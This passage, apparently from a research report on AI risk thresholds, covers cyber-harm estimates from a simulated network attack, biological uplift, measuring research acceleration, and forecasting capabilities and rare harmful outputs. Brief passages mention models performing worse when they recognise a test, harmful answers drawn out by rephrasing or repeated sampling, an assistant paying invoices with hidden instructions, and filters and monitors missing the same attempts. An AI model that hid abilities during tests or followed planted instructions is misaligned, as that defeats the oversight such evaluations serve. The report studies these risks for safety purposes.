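For large companies, the success rate comes from a test called The Last Ones, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to simulate an attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues set the success rate at 0.60.

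They then multiply the added harm by a number that represents how the developer releases the model. This number combines the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how many attacks they can run and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm a year | If the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
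| Weights published | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted access varies by attacker because few amateur criminals would pass an identity check, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate business. Only vetted access and internal use stay below $1 billion.

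### Which inputs come from data

| Input | Origin |
|---|---|
| Total harm from cybercrime | Surveys and spending data, scaled up partly by judgement |
| Success rate against large companies | AISI's test |
| Division of the total among pathways | Chosen so that the rows add up to $500 billion |
| Increase in attempts | Chosen for illustration |
| Success rates on the other pathways | Chosen for illustration |
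| Release multipliers | Chosen for illustration |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Set to zero |

The $67.9 billion is 13.6% of the baseline, so the calculation amounts to an assumption that public access to the model would increase cybercrime by about a seventh. The conclusion about public access would hold with a much smaller increase, since Lukosiute and colleagues point out that only 0.2% would add $1 billion. Even if the baseline were $100 billion, a 1% increase would add that much. The conclusion can therefore hold despite large errors in the inputs, but mainly because $1 billion is such a small part of the total. It would be hard to confirm because the data on cybercrime are, according to Lukosiute and colleagues, too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI.

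The division of the $500 billion among pathways looks doubtful. Anterola and colleagues assign $155 billion a year to ransomware and related takeovers of company networks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. In one of that study's ransomware scenarios, a successful attack costs $800,000, about five times the average ransom payment. If that ratio held everywhere, ransomware would cost about $4 billion a year, and $155 billion is almost 40 times that. The comparison is rough, since the ratio may differ for large companies. The table also counts the whole $500 billion as damage from successful attacks, although a fifth of it is spending on prevention.

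Moving money from one pathway to another doesn't change the total much, because the model adds between 12% and 24% to existing harm in each of the six pathways that account for nearly all the added harm. But a developer who wanted to know which pathway to limit could not rely on the table.

The 0.60 is a success rate measured in a simulation. According to a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the simulated network has no active defenders, contains a path deliberately built in for the attacker and does not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The attacker also starts inside the network. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate by multiplying estimates for each phase of a ransomware attack, and got 0.084. Leaving out the first break-in and the final payoff, which the simulation doesn't test, raises that to only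 about 0.17. They call the difference an open question and use 0.60. Using 0.084 would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

The least certain input may be the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues base it on the number of attacks today, but note that automation could let one criminal make far more attempts. Computing costs would not prevent this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run on the simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model completed the attack.

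The formula also counts only the extra attempts. If existing phishing criminals used the model too, and their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, they would cause another $16 billion of harm. Better defence would reduce the harm, but Anterola and colleagues calculate that $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders used AI to cancel all the added harm in the first two groups of pathways.

The conclusion about vetted access is much less certain. If its multipliers are too low by a factor of just over three, the added harm exceeds $1 billion. Nobody has measured most of the things these multipliers represent, such as how often criminals pass identity checks.

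Rare, severe attacks contribute almost nothing to the total, because the calculation assumes that a model like Mythos Preview gives the most capable attackers little help. That could change with a more capable model. In its study of computer worms, GovAI concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the powerful exploits that such worms need, data-damaging worms alone would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year.

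### The proposed cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a developer to add safeguards once its model's rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix in advance the number of attempts, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The budget matters because models get further when they can process more text, and AISI found no sign in its tests that this improvement levels off.

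The threshold applies if the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of true completion rates that fit the results, is above zero. For 2 completions in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. This condition is meant to avoid relying on one lucky attempt, but it makes no difference because the lower end is above zero whenever the model has succeeded even once. The number of attempts matters far more, since a model that completes the attack 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all 10 attempts and about a 4% chance of failing all 30.

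Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one such case. UK AISI / CAISI tested it in July 2026, shortly before the company planned to publish its weights, and the model completed the attack once in 10 attempts. That one completion would have triggered the proposed threshold, but another set of 10 attempts could easily have produced none. The planned form of release also matters, because developers can't monitor users or withdraw access once people have copies of the weights. To add those safeguards, Moonshot would have had to change its release plan.

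Outsiders can test the threshold, which is an advantage over the companies' wording. OpenAI reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 and AISI later reported 3, but either result would meet the threshold. Under a common rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to add safeguards in April 2026. Nobody can currently enforce such a rule. SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies.

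However, the threshold does not follow from backward analysis. Anterola and colleagues say that it would stay the same even if their harm figures changed, because it marks the point at which models first complete a whole attack. By their calculation, a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm through public access, if its effects on the other pathways matched those of Mythos Preview. That is nearly 50 times the $1 billion they use as a reference. The Last Ones doesn't measure how much a model helps with phishing or email fraud, where most of the harm arises. To derive a threshold from the $1 billion, they would need tests for those pathways and a way to link the scores to harm.

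By the summer of 2026, at least five models had completed the attack, so the threshold could no longer separate the leading models. Anterola and colleagues intend it as the lowest of several thresholds. Higher ones would cover finding unknown software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended networks. AI systems had already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, so they had also passed the first of these higher thresholds for that kind of target.

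### Why biology gave no number

For biological weapons, the companies already agree more closely on wording. Their lower thresholds all describe significant help to people with limited training or resources. But Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's threshold, so companies with similar wording could still make different decisions.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula as for cyber attacks, but measure harm in casualties. They divide the pathway into six stages. Some depend mainly on information, and others on materials and practical skill. AI has so far helped most with information. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of completing the planning and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing everything after it. Perfect help with planning would only raise its overall chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000.

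This is reassuring only while the practical stages stay difficult. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that specialised design software and laboratory automation are making some of them easier. A group may also have several ways to complete a stage, and a single low probability for that stage would then understate the risk.

Nobody has a real-world figure like the 1 in 10,000 given for the invented group. Very few deliberate biological attacks are on record, and they differ greatly from one another. In the modern era, there have been practically no successful sophisticated attacks. Analysts therefore can't calculate from past cases how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people a successful attack would harm. Experts can estimate these numbers, but there is no record of outcomes to check the estimates against.

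Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covered the whole pathway, that several organisations had validated, and that leading models had not already mastered, but found none. Models have reached the top of some written knowledge tests. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. Neither kind of test shows whether someone could carry out the later stages.

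Anthropic's uplift trials come closer. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had chosen as a warning level. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the published results had no confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

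Anterola and colleagues instead describe a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if at least 10% of the simulated results exceeded a set increase, such as a doubling, and if the increase came mainly from the practical stages. Greater disagreement among experts would usually make the threshold easier to reach, which is cautious. But a ratio alone can't be compared with a tolerance for deaths. Doubling a chance of one in a billion adds far less risk than doubling a chance of one in a hundred, and the baseline needed to distinguish the two cases is missing.

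### Measuring acceleration in AI research

The third danger is that AI systems might take over much of the work of improving AI. Faster progress could leave defenders less time to prepare for each new model, make models harder to understand, and make people more likely to lose control of them. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model these pathways because nothing like this has happened before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly finds that a lack of relevant historical data hinders attempts to measure the risk of losing control.

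They therefore looked for a threshold that all three companies had already accepted in some form. The companies describe acceleration differently, but the first two companies' descriptions can be compared by how much extra progress each allows.

| Company | Threshold | Extra progress when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the expected speed, which it explains as two years' progress in one | 12 months |
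| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 speed for "several months" | 12 months, if "several" means three |
| Google DeepMind | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No figure |

Three months at five times the usual speed produces 15 months' worth of progress, which is 12 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues propose this as the common threshold. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and compare each company's new model with one it released at least three months earlier:

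acceleration = points gained per year ÷ usual points gained per year

On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. Scores therefore rose at a rate of about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well below the fivefold threshold. To reach the threshold, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 30 points higher than Opus 4.5, instead of 16.

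The comparison between the companies no longer holds if a smaller acceleration continues. A year at 2.7 times the usual speed would give about 20 months of extra progress. If AI had caused the acceleration, that much extra progress would exceed Anthropic's threshold, but the acceleration would never trigger the proposed one.

The index also can't show why progress has become faster. A company might have bought more computers, for example. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether other inputs changed, but add that faster progress might justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because it makes other risks grow faster too. But the number five comes from company policies and wasn't calculated from a tolerable level of harm, so if the companies have accepted too much risk, the common threshold is too lax as well.

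### Can these thresholds apply to unfinished systems?

If a developer applied the cyber calculation directly to a checkpoint, the result would be reassuring whatever the model could do, because the release multiplier is close to zero while the model is still inside the company. For an early decision, the developer has to use the multiplier for the release it plans, and reconsider if those plans change.

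The completion test gives little warning either. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the attack's 32 steps in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. Neither completed the attack, so a developer that looked only at completions would have seen no change between them. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed it in more than half its attempts.

The average number of steps would have shown progress sooner, but it doesn't reliably predict completions. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps, yet Mythos Preview completed the attack far more often. Results can also change between checkpoints of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the 6 completions in 10 came from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had reported on before, which completed the attack 3 times.

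The measure of acceleration comes even later because it needs the score of an existing model, and whatever sped up the work on that model did so before the model could contribute to research. The calculation also uses release dates, because companies don't always publish when a model became available internally. A company could therefore appear to be progressing more slowly by delaying a release, even while its researchers were already using the model to build the next one.

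## Predicting the finished system from early measurements

The checkpoint limit of 0.23 in the fraud example was based on the assumption that later training and tools would add 0.10 to the score. To replace that assumption with evidence, a developer has to predict how much the rest of the initial training will add, how much further training and tools will add, and how often rare behaviour will appear once millions of people use the system.

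### From a small or partly trained model to the full one

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers use larger networks and more data, and a scaling law is a formula for that fall. The most common one is

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Developers find the constants by fitting the curve to models they have trained. If a is 0.3, for example, a network with ten times as many parameters halves the second term. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the constants, and calculate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

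The constants in a scaling law are hard to estimate. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should increase the size of the network much faster than the amount of data, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both should grow at the same rate. By the later standard, many early language models had too little training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the trouble with small models to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how fast the network adjusts. Of the combinations of settings the researchers drew at random, 7.9% came close to the best possible loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. They could not estimate the scaling law reliably from 16 combinations at each size and needed 256. A developer who tunes small models badly makes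 them look worse than they are, and may then expect too much improvement from size.

Long extrapolations remain risky even with careful tuning. Laws fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters still worked at 268 million, about eight times the largest of them. For still larger models, separate samples of training runs gave very different predictions because each implied a different value of E, the level at which the curve levels off. Researchers can't estimate E precisely until the curve begins to flatten.

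The developer could forecast loss perfectly and still not know whether the office assistant can pass for a manager, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a particular skill may affect only a small part of it. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but Lourie and colleagues warn that this no longer holds when the data changes. If the developer added recordings of business calls to the full model's training data, its loss would no longer be comparable with the small models' loss.

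Direct evidence on task scores is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably in only 18 (39%). In the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on experimental details. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and then fell in one study but improved steadily in another, where the models were trained differently and each question had more answer options.

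Later results are better, at least for tests on which small models already have some success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from training compute:

−log Q = A / Cᵅ

Here Q is the share of tasks that the model solves, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. The Apple researchers fitted A and α separately for each of 12 tests, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used in the fit. The predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a set of school mathematics problems.

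A small measurement error can change the outcome. Suppose the developer of the office assistant builds two small versions of it, with the same tools and later training as the planned product. The first, trained with one unit of compute, passes for a manager in 10% of test calls. The second, trained with ten units, does so in 20%. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies −log Q by 0.70, so the formula predicts 32% after 100 units, just within the 33% limit. If the second version had scored 22%, a difference of two calls in a test of 100, the prediction would be 37% and the project would fail.

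*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on other models' published checkpoints to predict how scores develop. It reports that the network's predictions on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and that the network also worked for model families not in its training data.

These methods are least useful when models score close to chance, which is when developers setting an early threshold most need them. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from their fit because those scores were too noisy. A test of a dangerous ability is usually so hard that early models fail nearly all of it, so developers have little except such scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's simulated network attack, and no curve through two zeros could have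 predicted the jump to Mythos Preview.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers used to disagree about whether such jumps were real. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities were absent from small models and appeared suddenly above a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method might create the jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If its chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of earning the point rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A tester who scored each step separately would have seen the improvement earlier.

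The scoring method explains some sudden jumps in capability, but not all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add long numbers. Among models of the same size, they changed only the random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to handle numbers longer than those in training and a group that had not, with few in between. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group. The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one.

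Researchers found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, randomised the last part of each, and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the right format and scored close to zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Every copy of a version three times larger learned the format.

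A developer usually trains the full model only once, so an average over small trial runs can be misleading. If three in ten trial runs of the office assistant scored 0.8 and the others scored zero, the average would be 0.24, which is within the limit of 0.33. But the finished assistant would have a 30% chance of scoring far over the limit. Zhao and colleagues advise forecasters to predict the chance that a run succeeds separately from the score of a successful run.

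Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints from ten training runs at each of five model sizes. One test was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and each run usually learned it between one checkpoint and the next.

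The researchers also looked for the cause. A language model's attention heads determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. The researchers took the last checkpoint that failed the test and replaced the patterns in at most 16 of its heads with those from the following checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint had therefore lacked very little, but this was not visible in its test result.

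So a developer who tests a checkpoint a third of the way through training can't treat a score of zero as a sign that the ability is far off. Testing more often would help the developer notice a jump in ability sooner, but not predict it. These experiments used simple tasks and models that are tiny by current standards. Larger models learned the skills earlier and more reliably, so chance may matter less for a leading model on easy tasks. Nobody has trained a leading model dozens of times to find out whether chance matters on hard tasks.

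### From the bare model to the model with further training and tools

After the initial training, developers train a model further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between two possible effects of this further training, making a model more likely to do things it could already do and giving it new abilities. Testers can look for existing abilities at a checkpoint, for example by trying many prompts, but no prompt will reveal an ability that the model will only gain through later training. The type of training doesn't determine which effect to expect. A model can learn something new by imitating very good demonstrations, while training by trial and reward may only strengthen existing behaviour if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

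The gains can be large even without further training. *TRACE* (2026) compares several ways of improving a model on 129 tasks that involve using software tools during a conversation. The original model scored 0.411 out of 1. Training aimed at two weaknesses, recovering from permission errors and reasoning about dates, raised the score to 0.560. Optimising the prompts instead, without changing the model, raised it to 0.520. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have missed most of the possible improvement. The number of tasks completed perfectly rose less, from 19 to 26, and is the better measure if a criminal needs every step to work.

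Gains on office tools are weak evidence about voice imitation, but they give a sense of scale. If the office assistant just met the checkpoint limit and then also gained 0.149 instead of the expected 0.10, it would finish with a score of 0.38 and add about $46 million of harm a year, compared with the $40 million allowed.

Forecasts of future models also depend on how much effort testers assume will go into drawing out the models' abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that by early 2026 AI systems would score 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, with little such effort and 85% with much more. A developer whose limit lay between those figures would have reached opposite decisions from the two forecasts.

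Users can also raise a model's score by letting it try again. Krajewski and colleagues measured how often models solved a programming task at least once in several attempts, and found that extra attempts helped more for models trained with more compute. A developer who measured the benefit of ten attempts on a small trial model would therefore underestimate it for the full one. Whether the benefit matters depends on the crime. An attacker looking for a software flaw can often try again after a failure, but a fraudster whose first call fails may have alerted the company.

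Models may also do better when users supply useful material with a question. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore predicts scores from both the length of that material and training compute. In the fraud example, a criminal might give the assistant a year of a manager's emails, and a test with one-line instructions would not measure how much the emails helped.

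Testers need a rule for how much effort to put into raising a model's score, and how much is enough remains an open question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the score a model would reach after as much improvement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It says that tests should use models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. It also concedes that there is always some further way to improve a model's score. To be safe, testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

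For an early unit, the relevant bad actor is one who will exist after release and may know techniques that nobody has yet discovered. The DeepMind paper warns that such a discovery could reveal that a released model lacked sufficient safeguards. Company policies say little about how companies allow for future techniques. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 25% for its treatment of later improvements, because it seemed to include a buffer for them but did not explain which improvements the buffer covered. They add that the problem is greater for reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, because users can often improve the results by paying for more computation.

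A developer can replace part of the prediction with a measurement. It can give a copy of the checkpoint a shortened version of the later training and a prototype of the planned tools, then test it. The result will still be too low if the full training would add more, but it is better evidence than the bare checkpoint's score.

These predictions assume that the model performs in tests as it would elsewhere. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, answering more cautiously or failing at tasks it can do. More test queries don't help if the model recognises those too.

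### From a few test queries to millions of uses

A small test can miss behaviour that is almost certain to appear after release. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. After release, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and ten million are nearly certain to.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast rare behaviours from tests in which they never appear. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that exact query shows the behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, a tester who asks it once will almost certainly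 see a refusal and record a zero, but someone who asks it 10,000 times will get the instructions about once on average.

Elicitation probabilities differ greatly between queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few highest. The researchers therefore forecast how the highest ones grow as the number of queries rises. They define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and assume that

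−log Q(n) = c / nᵇ

This is the same curve Krajewski and colleagues used for test scores, with the number of queries in place of compute. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and the formula corresponds to one of them. Jones and colleagues estimate c and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

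Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The formula then takes off another quarter for each further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries (n) | −log Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n reaches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
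| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 50 | Forecast |

From such a curve, a developer can forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among the next 100,000, or the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level. The developer can also use the OR-gate rule, treating each query as a separate route, to estimate the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour. This chance can be high even when no single query is risky. For example, it is 63% for 10,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

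To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each, designed to get the information from another model. They used a small sample of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a large sample would be, then compared the forecast with the actual figure. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were at most ten times too high or too low. Across all the combinations they tried, with 100 to 1,000 queries in the small sample and 10,000 to 90,000 in the large one, the share was 72%.

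The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the highest ten. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

An error of up to ten times is acceptable for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but too large for the hospital example, where the estimate was only five times the tolerance. Forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by more than three on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than two percentage points.

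To save computing time, the main experiments also used a measure narrower than harm, usually the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. The model could have said the same thing in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated whole answers and searched them for a key term. In some of its cases, the riskiest query had an elicitation probability below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger sample. The forecast gave warning in 75% of these cases and would have falsely reassured a developer in the rest.

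The method can also be applied when no one is trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different jobs, such as sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was wrong by 5 percentage points on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real job.

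### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeatedly asking the same question takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity while it writes, so that harmful answers become common. For each harmful answer, they calculate how much less likely the original model was to write it and reduce its weight in the estimate accordingly.

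Suppose half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful answer. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 250 harmful ones to use in the estimate, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

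Testing only one answer per request can miss many of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In one experiment, five safety-trained models were given 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 answers sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The safest of the five models went from 0.3% to 17.9%. Changing the number of samples could also change which of two models looked safer.

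Small changes in wording had a similar effect. The researchers had another AI model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Rephrasing one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that another user who asks for the same thing will not get a harmful answer.

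Testers can deal with this by sampling many wordings. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they divided the requests at random, so nearly every question had some wordings in both groups. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar questions more strongly than forecasts about new questions. It also covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. An AI judge, which can make mistakes, decided which answers were harmful.

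### When the users or their queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same mix as the test queries and differ only in number. They did not study what happens when the mix changes. Suppose a developer tests the office assistant with queries from ordinary office workers, and one query in a million gets help with fraud. After release, 1% of queries come from criminals using a shared trick that works once in 100 tries. In a million queries, office workers get about one harmful answer and criminals get about 100. The forecast for office workers was right, but the total is about 100 times higher than forecast.

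More test queries from office workers would not have revealed this, because the developer needed queries from criminals, or at least a guess at what they would try. Criminals also change their methods when the model refuses. New customers can change the mix of queries without bad intent, for instance if a bank starts using the assistant to approve payments. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the system is in use. Past use is a poor guide for a model with a new ability, because people will ask it for things that earlier models could not do.

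A change in the model has a similar effect. Both research groups made forecasts about the same model they had tested, not a later version. A developer could measure elicitation probabilities at a checkpoint, but later training might teach the model to refuse or give it new dangerous knowledge. The forecast would then describe the checkpoint rather than the model being released.

### What each early unit can support

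The table shows which decisions each kind of early result can justify. An entry in the last column means the developer needs a later test, or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the prediction.

| Unit | What a result can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | Deciding which tests and safeguards to prepare, from trends on tests that earlier models can partly do | Ruling out an ability because no earlier model has it |
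| Small trial models | Comparing designs; predicting scores for a model several times larger that learns from the same data | Predictions for tasks that every small model fails, or for new training data |
| Checkpoint | Stopping or adding safeguards after a high score | Treating a low score as proof that the same run won't learn the skill later |
| Component, such as a filter | Estimating how often it fails on a stated mix of queries | Estimating how often it fails against people who study it and adapt |
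| Finished model without tools | A minimum estimate of ability, after varied prompts, repeated attempts and some further training | A maximum estimate of what it can do with future tools and techniques |
| Whole system before release | Rough forecasts of rare behaviour for up to about a hundred times as many queries as in the test | Forecasts for new kinds of users or uses |

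## Estimating harm before there is any experience of the system

Even if a developer could predict the office assistant's abilities perfectly, including how often it would pass for a manager on the phone, the developer would still not know how much money criminals would steal with its help. That amount depends on who uses the assistant, what software they connect it to, and how criminals and their victims respond. Any estimate of it also depends on whether the analysts have thought of the right crimes.

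### Pathways that nobody has listed

A harm estimate covers only the pathways that analysts listed, which for the office assistant were supplier fraud, phone scams and blackmail. After release, some companies might let the assistant approve small invoices by itself, and a criminal might discover that it pays any invoice containing certain hidden instructions. This crime doesn't involve deceiving an employee, so the fraud formula omits it and a test of voice imitation wouldn't detect it.

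Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way in which AI could cause harm, partly because there are so many combinations to consider. Just 20 relevant abilities, areas of knowledge and tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors look at pairs, but suggest starting from known and imagined threats for larger groups instead of going through every combination. They deliberately cover many pathways in little depth because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

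*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, so they may miss crimes that a fraud investigator could easily have named. Outside reviewers can help fill those gaps, but for a pathway that nobody understands yet, the developer can only leave room in the budget.

Analysts could use old lists to decide how much of the budget to reserve for unlisted pathways. If last year's list covered the pathways behind 70% of this year's losses, they might reserve $30 million of the $100 million budget instead of the $20 million in the example. But one year of losses consists mostly of common, small harms, so it is weak evidence of how many catastrophic pathways are missing or how many new ones a more capable system will open.

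### Too little experience to measure rates

Engineers can measure the rate of a rare failure if they have enough operating time. To be 95% confident that the annual chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 years of operation without one. A pump manufacturer can collect those years by running 3,000 pumps for one year. An AI developer wouldn't get equivalent evidence from 3,000 copies of a model, because every copy has the same flaws and could fail in the same circumstances. The developer will also have replaced the model long before it builds up a comparable record.

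Records of existing crime help estimate harm from familiar pathways, but they are rough too. The estimate of global cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues use is uncertain by a factor of ten, and there are hardly any records for biological weapons.

### People who adapt

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a formula with a fixed chance of success per attempt will underestimate the risk from attackers who send deceptive messages, because they learn from their first 100 failures before they make the next attempt. A criminal who has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and learns nothing, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If he would learn enough from 50 failures to raise his chance to 3% on each later attempt, the overall chance is 87%.

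Criminals also learn whom to attack. Suppose that, with the assistant's help, they get past the payment checks 5% of the time at careful companies and 50% at careless ones, and that one company in five is careless. If they choose targets at random, their average success rate is 0.14, which is below the limit of 0.2 from the backward analysis. If they learn to aim half their attempts at careless companies, the average rises to 0.275, and the assistant exceeds the limit even though its abilities haven't changed.

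Victims also adapt, so an estimate that ignores adaptation could be too high or too low, and it is hard to predict which side will learn faster.

### Safeguards that fail together

A developer might protect the assistant with a filter that reads requests and a monitor that reads answers. If each misses 10% of criminal attempts and the misses are independent, 1% of attempts will get past both. But a request in a rare language might get past both because neither works well in that language. If every attempt that gets past one safeguard also gets past the other, 10% of attempts will get past both.

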